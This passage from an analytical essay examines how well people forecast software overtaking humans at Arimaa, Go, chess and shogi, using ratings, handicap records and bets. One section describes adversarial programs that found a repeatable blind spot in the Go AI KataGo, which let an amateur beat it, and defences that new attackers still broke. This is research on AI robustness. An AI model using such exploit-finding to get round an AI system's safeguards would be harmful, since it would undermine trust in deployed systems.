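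Wu also dealt with a trick that had worked against most strong programs. A human who was losing could sacrifice several pieces to start an attack on the goal. The program would take the pieces and consider itself further ahead, although the fight near the goal would decide the game before the extra material mattered. In the new version, g is the chance that Gold soon wins through such an attack, q is the same chance for Silver, and p is the chance that Gold wins if the game goes on. Gold's total chance of winning is

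g + p(1 − g − q).

Suppose Gold has a 90% chance of winning from a quiet position. Taking a sacrificed piece would give Silver a 30% chance of winning at once, but raise Gold's chance to 95% if Silver doesn't. Gold's overall chance would fall to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%, so Sharp would look for a safer move. This change gained about 15 points.

If the gains are additive, the four changes account for about 210 points in self-play. Wu attributes the rest to many smaller refinements, faster code and a new way of organising the search that he introduced in 2014.

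Human players' discoveries also helped Sharp. Wu trained the model on human games, and the rule about placing pieces came from human strategy. The formula Sharp used for the value of the pieces came from an anonymous member of the Arimaa forum. Some of the exploration that kept people ahead of Bomb therefore made it easier to write Sharp, which overtook them.

Other programmers had tried alternatives to the chess model. Some used Monte Carlo tree search, which searches by sampling many lines of play, and another examined only a few moves chosen by matching patterns. Wu reports no significant success for either approach. More promisingly, Hrebejk showed in 2013 that a program could learn a strong evaluation from expert games. His program Drake did very well for a newcomer the following year but did not threaten the leaders.

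### The 2015 match

Sharp's results before the match suggested that it had become much stronger. It won 18 games in a row in the computer championship and a preliminary fast tournament, then scored 28–2 in the screening games against people. That score corresponds to a lead of about 460 rating points over those opponents, who may have been weaker than the defenders.

The defenders had no practice games against the new version. They could learn something from games against older versions, but the 2014 version was rated more than 300 points lower on the site and lacked the new evaluation terms. In 2003, by contrast, human players had a summer to work out how to beat a version of Bomb that did not change.

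Sharp won 7–2. The prize required at least two wins against each of the three defenders, so Sharp must have beaten one of them 3–0 and the other two 2–1. If it had lost one more game to either of those two, Wu would not have won the prize, despite a 6–3 score overall. A program exactly as strong as its opponents has a 9% chance of winning at least seven of nine games, so the match alone is only moderate evidence that Sharp was stronger.

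Judging by the ratings, Sharp had no realistic hope of winning without its jump in strength, and even with it may have needed some luck. Suppose that Sharp's 2014 version was about as strong as the programs that had lost the previous five matches, 218 points below the defenders. Without further improvement, its chance of beating all three would have been about 1 in 500. If it gained 315 points, as its site rating indicates, it led the defenders by 97 points and had about a 34% chance. If it gained the full 400 points measured in self-play, it led by 182 and had about a 58% chance.

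Wu told Harvard SEAS that he had entered the competition confident but had never expected to win so decisively. He also said that one of his experiments that year had, by luck, led to a huge improvement.

The Challenge ended when the prize, by then $12,000, was awarded, so no later official match tested whether people could retake the lead after studying Sharp. In an article on the match, Lewis, a philosopher and former British under-21 chess champion, asked whether Arimaa still had any reason to exist and considered how the players might regroup after Syed stepped down as organiser that May. Sharp in 2015 was probably much weaker than software could become. Wu still considered its opening play particularly weak, and he later wrote KataGo, which learned Go through self-play.

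### Which forecasts were right

Fotland was right in 2003 that people were weak enough for a program to overtake them quickly. However, Bomb had already lost its lead when the first official match began in February 2004. Fotland had judged the gap correctly but had not accounted for how fast people would improve, and his forecast about the prize was wrong by eleven years.

After the 2004 match, Fotland concluded that human play was improving faster than the programs. He gave no date, but if his conclusion is read as a forecast that humans would stay ahead, it was right for the next eleven years. His reason held for 2003 but is a weaker explanation of the years after 2005, when the leading program stopped improving because he had stopped working on it. His technical forecast has held up better. He wrote that a strong Arimaa program would need to evaluate difficult strategic questions accurately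 and search deeply but selectively, and Wu improved Sharp in both ways.

Syed's forecast that pure look-ahead would not beat the best human before 2020 was never properly tested, because Sharp combined look-ahead with a detailed evaluation and a model trained on human games. Syed also allowed that advances in artificial intelligence might bring the date forward, so a win in 2015 does not contradict him. He intended the Challenge to reward progress in software rather than hardware, and Wu won it largely through better software. But another hope stated in the 2004 rules was that the Challenge would produce new techniques in artificial intelligence, and Sharp was still mainly a chess-like program with some machine learning added.

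In 2006, Syed argued that even by 2020, people would not have studied Arimaa as thoroughly as chess or Go. That was almost certainly true, and Wu thought players were still refining their strategy after his win. But having more left to learn was not enough to keep humans ahead, because they also started out weaker. Software overtook them nine years after Syed made his argument.

The editor who argued with Juhnke on Wikipedia in 2010 predicted that a program would need 50 years to win the Challenge, but it took only five. He doubted that there were even 20 Arimaa programmers, and he was right that this shortage had held the programs back. But he was wrong to expect it to keep progress slow for decades. Because so few people had worked on the programs, many possible improvements had not yet been made, and one determined programmer could make a large difference.

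Juhnke's article appeared in February 2014, fourteen months before Sharp's victory. He wrote that Arimaa had withstood enough serious attempts that people no longer needed to argue that it was resistant to computers. He explained that people had overtaken Bomb by finding strategies that the game had always contained, which fits the events of 2003 well. But he did not give a date for when software would overtake people, and explaining how people gained the lead in 2003 could not show how long they would keep it after 2014.

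The headroom method could have produced a better date in 2005, but only by luck. A forecaster could have taken the 340-point gap implied by Heinemann's win, added the 150-point lead needed to beat three defenders, and assumed that software would improve by 50 points a year, the usual rate for chess, while humans did not improve. The forecast would have been the end of 2014, only four months early. But the gap was estimated from eight games, human players did improve, and the best program went three years without improving before Sharp's late jump made up the difference.

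## Checking the method on Go, 1997 to 2017

Go should have been easier to forecast than Arimaa. Professionals had studied Go for centuries, so the best players were unlikely to improve much in ten or twenty years. The date when software would overtake them therefore depended almost entirely on how far behind it was and how fast it improved.

The opposing argument is that the same centuries of study had put professionals so far above any program that software might need many decades to catch up. Both arguments can be right about the players, who could have a large lead over software and little room to improve.

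In the late 1990s, even the size of the gap was unclear. In November 1997, the program HandTalk won two of three games against trainee professionals with an 11-stone head start, according to computer-go.info, a site that lists matches between people and Go programs. At one stone a year, the long-run rate that Grace found, programs would have caught up with the trainees around 2008. But people who had studied a program could give it far more stones and still win. By July 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur about ten ranks below the trainees, had beaten HandTalk after giving it 17 stones. That August, Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur who also writes Go programs, gave Fotland's Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won. At the same rate, programs would have taken until 2027 to make up 29 stones.

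### Forecasts from 1997

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reports this prediction and his reason, which was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. His reason describes the gap between humans and software, but not how much either side could still improve. Even with a gap of 29 stones, software would have taken a century only if it gained less than 0.3 stones a year. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than 19 years after Hut's prediction.

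In the same article, Fotland said that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program had to play intelligently, like a person. He didn't say when software would overtake people, but his argument was about how much software could still improve. His own program used about 1,100 patterns and considered only 5 or 10 of the roughly 200 legal moves on a typical turn. He was right that searching more moves would not be enough on its own, but the methods that eventually worked did not need programmers to write down what people knew.

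Players of a betting game, the Foresight Exchange, made a better forecast than Hut. In August 1997, Finney reported in the mailing-list post *Re: Computers and games* that they gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Finney expected the computers of 2020 to be much more powerful and to have better software, so both his reasons concerned improvement on the computer's side. The bettors favored the correct outcome, which came almost three years before the deadline, although one outcome cannot show whether 60% was the right probability.

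### What Monte Carlo tree search changed

A Go program could not base its evaluation on material, as chess programs and Bomb did, because a stone's worth depends on which groups of stones will survive. In 2006, researchers published a method that did not need an evaluation formula.

IEEE Spectrum describes the simplest form of this method, Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records only who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random games after one move lead to a win 73% of the time and those after another only 54%, the first move looks better. Each result updates the statistics for every move on the path to that position. The program then runs more simulations on the promising moves, while still trying some it has hardly explored.

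When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, not the one with the highest percentage, because a high percentage from only a few games, such as seven wins in ten, could easily be luck. A move that wins 65,000 games in 100,000 has good evidence behind it. The search is very selective. In an example from Müller's *Computer Go Research* (2015), Fuego, a program he helped to write, spent more than 14,000 of its 18,000 simulations on a single move. It looked 13.5 moves ahead on average and 31 at most. Strong programs also use patterns and simple tactical rules to make the simulated moves less random.

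The new method made programs stronger on the same hardware and raised *k*, the gain from each doubling of computing power. Before 2006, the best programs hardly benefited from faster processors, as computer-go.info explains, but tree search could use the extra speed. A forecaster who had measured *k* in 2005 would have expected little from ten more years of hardware progress.

### Tromp's bet

In 1997, the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when the first 1-dan program would appear. John Tromp, then a Dutch 1-kyu player, thought the answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. Tromp doubted that people would make such forecasts with their own money at stake. His challenge did not mention how much either side could still improve.

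They settled the bet in London at the end of December 2010 with a match of up to seven games. In a poll in the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters backed Tromp and 7 backed the computer. Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0. In January 2012, he lost a rerun 3–1 to a different program, Zen.

Tromp won his bet, but software passed his test only about a year after the deadline. The choice of program may have decided the outcome. Zen had already reached 3 dan on the KGS server in 2009, but its author did not enter it in the 2010 match.

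Tromp had also improved, and by 2010 he was a European 2 dan. If the Dutch and European grades are comparable, he had gained two ranks since making the bet, which equals about two years of software progress at a stone a year. An amateur can have plenty of headroom even if professionals had little, so a forecast about a particular amateur needs a separate estimate of that person's headroom.

### The handicap series

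After 2008, programs played professionals often enough for a forecaster to track the gap in handicap stones. These are the games on computer-go.info in which a program first beat a professional at each smaller handicap, plus the most recent four-stone win as of March 2014.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 |
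| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 |

The record fell by five stones in 5.6 years, or 0.89 a year. Four steps remained to reach an even game: three stones, two stones, the first move without compensation for White, and normal compensation. If human players did not improve, these steps would take another 4.5 years at that rate, so a program would first win an even game against a professional in September 2018.

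Human improvement hardly affects this date. If professionals gained one stone a decade, the crossover would move to April 2019. If they are three stones short of perfect play, as is usually guessed, the bound (G + R)/s would put the crossover no later than early 2022, however quickly they improved.

The choice of games matters more. Some of the professionals who lost the early games were low-ranked. Against 9-dan players, the record handicap fell only from seven stones in February 2009 to four in March 2014. The series also starts with four records in six months, and a forecaster who thought this burst was over would have started counting in February 2009.

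A record can also come from one lucky game, so it is better to count losses as well as wins. From September 2008 to mid-August 2009, programs won 3 games against professionals at seven stones and lost 10. By the Elo formula, they were about 210 points weaker than the professionals even with that handicap. This is roughly one stone at this level, so a fair handicap would have been about eight. From March 2012 to March 2014, programs won 6 games at four stones and lost 5, so four stones was about fair. This count leaves out an event in Tainan whose results are hard to assign to particular handicaps. The average dates of the two groups of games are four years apart, so the programs gained one stone a year.

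| Evidence available in March 2014 | Stones gained a year | Forecast of even play |
|---|---:|---|
| All records since August 2008 | 0.89 | September 2018 |
| Records against 9-dan players | 0.59 | January 2021 |
| Records since February 2009 | 0.39 | mid-2024 |
| Wins and losses at seven and four stones | 1.0 | January 2017 |

A single game can also change the forecast date. In June 2013, Zen won with a three-stone handicap against an opponent whom the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* calls a top professional. Computer-go.info gives only his rank on a Go server. Counting him as a professional would bring the first forecast forward from September 2018 to January 2017.

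We also don't know how hard the professionals were trying. In *The Shodan Go Bet*, John Fairbairn recalled taking a British shogi program to Japan, where a senior professional gave it a four-piece handicap and let it win. He suspected similar politeness in Go. Rina Fujisawa, a 12-year-old professional, was one exception. She said before her 2010 game against the program Erica that she would not go easy on it, and she won after giving it a six-stone handicap. If other professionals held back, the gap was larger than the series shows, and the forecast dates should be later.

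The programs also differed greatly in strength. Fuego's *Exhibition Games* records that Fuego lost badly to a 9-dan professional in 2012 even with a six-stone handicap, a few months after Zen had beaten Takemiya with four. The series therefore covers only the best program of the day.

### Forecasts during the plateau

People who followed these matches mostly expected a longer wait. In December 2010, Mike Novack wrote in *The Shodan Go Bet* that programs would almost certainly not match a high-ranking professional any time soon, even after another breakthrough as large as tree search. He gave no reason based on how much each side could still improve. Programs reached that level a little over five years later, after one breakthrough of that size.

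Another contributor, Magicwand, a 4-dan player on KGS, said he could not lose to a computer in his lifetime. His reason concerned how much software could still improve, since he thought programs would never read complicated positions well or judge the long-term value of strong groups. Within six months, Zen had a higher KGS rank than he did. However, Zen earned that rank in fast games, and a contributor to *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) estimated that such programs played about one stone worse in slower games.

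Zen's wins over Takemiya in March 2012 started another discussion, Althofer's *Provocative Question*. A contributor called Laman expected a program to win an even game against a professional in about ten years, without saying why. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three and a half years later. Another contributor, gowan, thought that strong professional play would need a new approach, because tree search still lacked a good way to evaluate positions. gowan gave no date but was right about what software needed.

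Althofer had become unsure. One and two years earlier, several programmers had told him that tree search would soon reach a limit, and he had believed them, but Zen kept improving. They were right to expect a limit but expected it too soon, since the handicap record kept falling until March 2012.

Only one contributor to the 2012 discussion, fwiffo, questioned the usual estimate that professionals were three or four stones from perfect play. He suspected the gap was larger, because chess programs had gone so far beyond the best humans, but he did not use this to predict a date.

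In July 2014, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had written game programs for decades, told IEEE Spectrum that a computer could plausibly beat the top professionals soon. Ten years earlier, he had not expected it in his lifetime. He and his co-authors thought adding more Go knowledge to tree search would eventually be enough. They reasoned from how much the software could still improve, and the direction of their reasoning was broadly right.

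The last poll before AlphaGo's first match, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015), closed on 3 October 2015, two days before play began. It offered voters a choice of years for when computers would reach 9 dan. Of the 21 voters, 3 chose 2020, 8 chose 2025, 6 chose 2030 and 4 chose 2035 or later. The median was 2025, although the question did not specify which kind of 9 dan.

The reasons were again about software. One participant predicted a date between 2030, if there was a breakthrough, and 2100, if programs had to wait for faster processors. Hyperpape chose 2030 partly because he thought a program had beaten the former champion Cho Chikun at three stones. Another member pointed out that it had lost. The best answer came from a member who gave no date but argued that Go programs improved in jumps, that tree search was probably close to its limit, and that a neural network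 might suggest a few good moves for tree search to choose between. DeepMind was already building a very similar system.

Müller was also cautious in his 2015 talk, given the day after Zen lost to two professionals at four stones. He said the gap was still large and quoted another researcher, Simon Lucas, who expected a program to beat the top humans in less than ten years. Lucas was right, but a win as late as 2024 would also have fit his forecast.

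### Why neural networks broke the trend

A neural network learns by adjusting millions of numbers until its answers fit the examples it is given. By 2015, networks trained on expert games could predict 55% of experts' moves. Müller thought that a network playing without search produced much more natural Go than Fuego did, but it was slow and made a few blunders in every game. He listed combining such networks with tree search as an unsolved problem.

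AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves, so that its search could ignore most of the others. A second network estimated each side's chance of winning from a position, providing the evaluation that Go programs had always lacked. AlphaGo combined this estimate with the results of simulated games. The search could also catch many of the networks' blunders.

The handicap series could not predict this because it tracked programs that used an older method and came mostly from small teams. Their progress had nearly stopped. At four stones against professionals, programs won 4 games and lost 2 in 2012, won 2 and lost 3 in 2013 and early 2014, and won 2 and lost 5 in 2015. The estimate of January 2017 was close to the real crossover partly by luck, because it was based on the old programs continuing to gain a stone a year, which they did not do.

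DeepMind's project was also missing from the record. The company played its first match in private in October 2015 and announced the result the following January. For more than three months, anyone relying on public matches would have thought that programs still needed a handicap of about four stones against professionals.

Programs other than AlphaGo improved rapidly after DeepMind published its method. Zen beat professionals at three stones in March 2016 and at two stones in June, then won one of three even games against Cho later that year. These programs had made no clear progress against professionals in the previous four years, so the method was probably more important than DeepMind's powerful computers.

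### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won three European championships in a row. He was strong by European standards but far below the best players. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), a forum member gave his world ranking as 539th and thought even that too high. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes two five-game matches. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0 and the faster, informal one 3–2.

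The first forecast in the table was that software would win a single even game against a professional of any rank in September 2018. The fair comparison is Fan's defeat, which came almost three years earlier. A win over a 9-dan player was forecast for January 2021, almost five years after Lee Sedol's first loss in March 2016.

Lee expected to win his match 5–0 or 4–1, judging AlphaGo by its games against Fan. Those games were reasonable evidence of the gap in October, but DeepMind then had another five months to improve the program, and Lee in effect treated that gain as too small to matter. AlphaGo won 4–1. A program as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, so the match by itself left some doubt about who was stronger.

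Early in 2017, the British Go Association reported that a new version of AlphaGo, playing anonymously online as Master, had won all 60 of its games against top professionals. Even allowing for luck, that score suggests a lead of at least 500 Elo points, although the games were fast. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had once said that AlphaGo could not beat him. By then he considered it too strong, according to a contributor to *Human level far below the optimum*. AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017.

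The crossover therefore came in March 2016 if the test was a match against one of the world's best players, and in May 2017 if the test was a match against the top-ranked player. Grace uses 2017, about 30 years after programs had passed the level of human beginners. The simplest forecast from 2014 was two and a half years late for the first date and 16 months late for the second. Most of the forum forecasts missed by much more.

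### When amateurs beat superhuman programs

Gailly had beaten HandTalk in 1998 by playing many games against it and learning its weaknesses. According to Computer-go.info, this had become harder since 2008, because tree search relies partly on chance and a program may not repeat the same blunder. Neural networks made some blunders repeatable again. If a network misjudges one kind of position, an opponent can keep steering the game towards it.

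The attacking program that learned to trap large rings of KataGo's stones found such a weakness in 2022. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers behind the program, studied its games and learned the method. He then won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo on a public server, without computer help during play. Between ordinary opponents, that score would suggest a lead of about 460 Elo points, but nobody thinks Pelrine is that much stronger than KataGo.

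Researchers from the same group, led by Tom Tseng, tested three defences in 2024. KataGo's developers had already created the first by adding hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to its training. For the other two, the researchers trained a program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built another with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each defended program still won most of their games, usually with another version of the ring.

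These results support part of an argument Fairbairn made in 2010. He thought that people could adapt to a program's mistakes, while the program would not detect them. But people needed much more help in Go than in Arimaa, where players found Bomb's weaknesses by themselves in one summer. Professionals had studied with superhuman Go programs for about five years before another program exposed the ring.

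The exploits do not show that people have caught up with software overall. Pelrine's method depends on an opponent that fails to notice the danger to its ring, and a competent human would usually save the stones. The method matters mainly for a forecast whose test allows human players to prepare with software. The defences tried by 2024 had not reliably fixed the weakness.

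## Comparing the record across chess, shogi and newer games

In Go, allowing for professionals to improve by one stone a decade moved the main 2014 forecast by only seven months, so extending the software trend alone would have given almost the same date. Because it is hard to estimate how much human players can still improve, it is worth checking whether this affects the forecast more in other games.

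### Levy's bet

In August 1968, David Levy, that year's Scottish chess champion, played a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh against John McCarthy, a leading researcher in artificial intelligence. Levy won, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. He was earning £895 a year, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

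The original stake in Levy's bet was £500, which *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) values at $1,250. That figure is easy to confuse with the final total of £1,250. The total grew because two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later bet £250 each, and Michie raised his share from £250 to £500 around 1974. Michie also bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop.

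Levy had easily beaten a program a few weeks before the party, and he thought McCarthy didn't realise how much there was in chess. He was judging the gap between his play and the program's, and the depth of the game. His own improvement was hardly a factor. His rating peaked at 2360 in 1971 and was 2320 in 1978.

At the end of 1968, the program Mac Hack had a rating of 1529. If the American and international ratings are comparable, software had to gain about 790 points, or roughly 80 a year, to reach Levy's level by the end of the bet. Over the long run, it gained about 43 a year, according to figures from AI Impacts. At that rate, it would have reached his level in 1987. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7, losing one game and drawing another. He did not lose a match to a program under serious conditions until December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

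In 1973, Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, which was about right. His other forecasts were less successful. He doubted that any program would become an International Master before 2000 and thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, pointing to more than two decades without new ideas in chess programming. Deep Thought tied for first in a tournament in 1988, ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years later.

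Levy later credited much of the programs' steady progress to their annual tournaments. Programmers talked during and between rounds and went home with one another's ideas. This produced regular gains without a breakthrough, and the programs improved more than he had expected.

### Chess champions and their programs

Grandmasters still competed seriously with programs after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs the following year. In 2006, the year the highest program rating passed the highest human rating, Kramnik lost to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer.

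A forecaster in 1995 could have used the Harvard Cup, a series of six contests, starting in 1989, between grandmasters and programs. The grandmasters scored 76% over the first three contests and 67% over the last three. By the Elo formula, their lead fell from about 200 points to 120 in a little over three years. At that rate, programs would have caught up around 1998 or 1999. The date is plausible, but the drop of about 80 points has a standard error of about 60, so the real rate could have been much faster or close to zero.

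This forecast doesn't need a separate figure for human improvement, because the scores already reflect what the grandmasters learned during those years. Estimating how much humans can still improve would help only if there were reason to expect them to start improving much faster or more slowly than before.

In chess, the best human players improved slowly. Kasparov's rating was 2775 in October 1989, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from May 2014. The top human rating therefore rose by about 4 points a year, while the best programs gained more than 40. Software that trails by 300 points and gains 43 a year catches up in 7.0 years if the players stand still and in 7.7 if they gain 4 a year. The players might have gained even less without software, since AI Impacts thinks that programs probably helped raise the human record.

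Ratings compare players with their contemporaries, so the best players may have improved more than their rating gains of 4 points a year suggest. They also still had plenty of room to improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back in front when programs first overtook them, and the handicap has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. But the champions were improving too slowly to affect the date when programs overtook them.

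### Atwood's forecast

In 2006, the programmer Jeff Atwood visited an exhibition on computer chess and concluded that software might have reached a turning point. He wrote that chess has so many possible positions that faster hardware and better algorithms were unlikely to matter much. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he wrote in the Coding Horror post *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* that he had been "totally completely wrong".

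The top program's rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year, whereas Atwood had in effect assumed a yearly gain close to zero. He mistakenly treated the size of the game as a limit on software. A huge number of positions makes a complete search impossible, but it does not determine how much a program can gain by searching better or judging positions more accurately.

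By his own figures, faster computers accounted for only a small part of the improvement. His PC examined 4.5 million chess positions a second in 2006 and 17.2 million ten years later, almost two doublings. At Grace's estimate of 30 to 60 points per doubling, the extra speed added 60 to 120 points. At 47 points a year, programs would have gained about 470 over the same period.

The contrast with Pocket Fritz 4 is even starker. It won a tournament in 2009 while running on a mobile phone, with a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. The rating is rough because it comes from one tournament against opponents well below the world's best, but the program clearly needed far less computing power than Deep Blue to play at grandmaster level.

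Atwood also expected AlphaGo to win only one or two games against Lee. He underestimated software, as Levy had in 1973, and no estimate of how much human players could still improve would have corrected either forecast.

### Shogi

Shogi resembles chess, but players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. This gives a program more moves to consider, and the board does not empty towards the end of the game as it does in chess. Shogi has had professionals for a long time, so a forecaster would have expected the best human players to improve slowly.

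The Japan Shogi Association restricted games between its professionals and programs from October 2005, which left forecasters with very few results. In March 2007, the title-holder Akira Watanabe beat Bonanza, the reigning computer champion, in a single game. Watanabe reportedly said in 2008 that he expected to keep beating programs for another ten years. Another champion, Yoshiharu Habu, had answered "2015" when asked in 1996 when a computer would beat him. The answer survives without his reasons, so it is unclear whether he was thinking about software, human players or both.

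Programs then played two five-game matches against teams of professionals. In 2013, the professionals won one game, drew one and lost three, and in 2014 they won one and lost four. Their combined score of 25% corresponds to a lead of about 190 points for the programs, although ten games are too few to estimate the lead precisely.

The 2014 match also tested the programs well against practised opponents. Each program ran on a single six-core processor, its author could not change it after a qualifying tournament in November 2013, and the professionals trained against it before the match. The professionals still lost, though practice may have helped in individual cases. Kohei Funae, who had lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013, beat the same version that December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to Shueso in March 2014 and again in July, in a game that took almost 20 hours.

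These professionals were strong, but the two highest-ranked were only 12th and 15th. If the best players were 200 points above the team, they were about level with the programs in 2014. This would fit Regan's remark in early 2015 that humans were barely holding on. In May 2017, Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, the Meijin titleholder, in both games of a match. Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo in the same month.

Software overtook humans in shogi in 2013 or 2017, depending on the test. The top rating on Floodgate, a server where shogi programs play each other, rose by 66 points a year from 2011 to 2014 and by almost 250 a year from 2014 to 2018. Most of those points came from games against other programs on varying hardware, so they exaggerate the gain against people. If shogi professionals improved by 4 points a year, as the top chess players did, accounting for this would lengthen a forecast based on the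 slower software rate by about 6%, a much smaller effect than that of the change in the software rate.

### Games meant to resist computers

Some designers have tried to invent games at which people would stay ahead of software. Juhnke observes that people usually call a chess variant computer-resistant only until somebody bothers to write a dominant program for it.

Chess960 comes closest to isolating the effect of human study. Its shuffled starting position makes memorised openings nearly useless, so players have much more to discover. Programs still kept their advantage, and Juhnke thinks stored openings had little to do with it. So having more to discover did not by itself protect human players. Programs were already very strong by the time of this comparison, so it can't show whether more room for discovery would have delayed the original crossover in chess.

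Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's variant added complexity instead. Seirawan chess gives each side two extra pieces, the hawk and the elephant, which are similar to the queen. He expected programs to find the larger game harder, but they kept their advantage over people. Complexity burdens people too, as Juhnke points out, and the result depends on which side it burdens more. When people and programs were still competitive at chess, human players liked to exchange queens and lock the pawns together, because people are good at understanding groups of pieces that stay where they are. A queen can change the position on the far side of the board in one move, so adding two similar pieces probably hurt the humans more than the programs.

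He makes a similar objection to Switch-Side Chain-Chess, in which players can swap sides during the game. A program can do this by changing one bit of memory, while a human has to rethink who owns every piece and who is ahead.

Donald Green designed the board game Octi to give each player a very large number of possible moves. Play usually builds up quietly until a sudden series of moves wrecks one player's position. By 2014, people could beat the top programs only by collecting small advantages before that happened. Juhnke wasn't sure even this would work if programmers were still making a serious effort.

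Octi's record illustrates why the absence of a winning program is weak evidence that a game is hard for software if no one has seriously tried to write one. Suppose that a serious programmer could write a program that beats human players within ten years at only half of all new games. If one game in ten attracts such a programmer, a game that is still unbeaten after ten years has about a 53% chance of being in the resistant half, barely above the initial 50%. If nine games in ten attract one, the chance rises to 91%. A forecaster therefore needs to know who has tried to write a strong program, and for how long.

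Arimaa did much better than Octi by this standard. Juhnke could name four people who had written champion programs for other games and then failed to beat the best Arimaa players. But despite their credentials, each of them may have done little continuous work on Arimaa, and a single persistent programmer eventually won the prize.

### The games side by side

The table gives the main inputs for each game. "Not measured" means this report has no usable figure, not that the value is zero.

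| Game | Age | Human study | Human trend | Software trend | Developer effort | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Centuries | Very deep, many professionals | Top rating up about 4 points a year, 1989–2014 | About 43 points a year, 1957–2006 | High, with annual tournaments from 1970 | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating |
| Arimaa | 12 years at crossover | Light, few players | At least 350 points in the first year, then not measured | About 26 points a year to 2010, then 90 | Low, often one or two active programmers | April 2015 |
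| Go | Over 2,000 years | Very deep, many professionals | Little measured change in opening play before 2016 | About a stone a year, then a plateau and a jump | Small teams, then DeepMind | March 2016 or May 2017 |
| Shogi | Centuries | Deep, many professionals | Not measured | 66 points a year to 2014, then almost 250, mainly against programs | High, with annual championships from 1990 | 2013 against professionals, 2017 against a champion |
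| Chess960 | Modern variant | Little opening study, but chess skill carries over | Not measured | Largely shared with chess | Largely shared with chess | No clear date, programs ahead |
| Seirawan chess | Modern variant | Little, but chess skill carries over | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No clear date, programs ahead |
| Octi | Modern game | Little | Not measured | Not measured | Some serious work, which had stopped by 2014 | Not established by 2014 |

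Software overtook human players first in chess, then in Arimaa, then in Go. Part of this order reflects when each game appeared, so it is an unreliable guide to the effect of human headroom. Arimaa's players had the most to discover, which would make Arimaa the last of the three to be overtaken if headroom kept people ahead, or the first if inexperience made them easy to beat. But software could not have overtaken people at Arimaa before it did at chess in 1997, because Syed had not invented Arimaa yet.

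Counting years from each game's first program, instead of comparing calendar dates, still doesn't make the games comparable. Chess took 49 years from the first complete program in 1957 to the rating crossover in 2006, and Arimaa took 12 years from Bomb's first version. But Arimaa programmers started with decades of chess research and much faster computers. Their programs also started close to the human level, while chess programs started at a beginner's level.

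The games differ in at least five ways that affect when software overtakes human players: the initial gap, how much human players could still improve, the amount of programming, the available computers and the methods programmers knew. Four dated crossovers are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The cases are also not independent, because programmers borrow from one another. Wu brought a chess technique to Arimaa, AlphaGo's methods strengthened the other Go programs, and a kind of neural network that improved shogi programs in 2018 spread to chess a few years later.

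A more useful comparison is how far each game's forecast moves when human improvement is left out. In chess it moves by about a tenth of the waiting time, and in Go by a few months. The effect is much larger in Arimaa. Bomb was already ahead of every human on the site in May 2003, so if players had not improved, the crossover would have come almost twelve years before Sharp's win. Human improvement clearly mattered in that first year, even if some of it came from learning to beat one program.

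For the old games, extending the software trend was therefore nearly as good as the full method, as long as the trend continued. Grace took this approach in January 2015, when she wrote, based on a chart of past programs, that Go software was not yet superhuman "but getting close". She did not need to estimate how much professionals could still improve. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol fourteen months later. However, "close" is too vague to score as a forecast, and she could not have predicted AlphaGo's jump from her chart.

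### Explanations offered after the event

In May 2015, a month after Sharp's victory, chris0033547 (2015) suggested in *humans beaten in the 2015 Arimaa match* that Go's long history might be one reason people had not yet lost at Go. Go players had had much more time than Arimaa players to find efficient ways to play. This explained the Arimaa result after the fact, but it also had a testable implication for Go. Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo five months later, and Lee Sedol lost five months after that.

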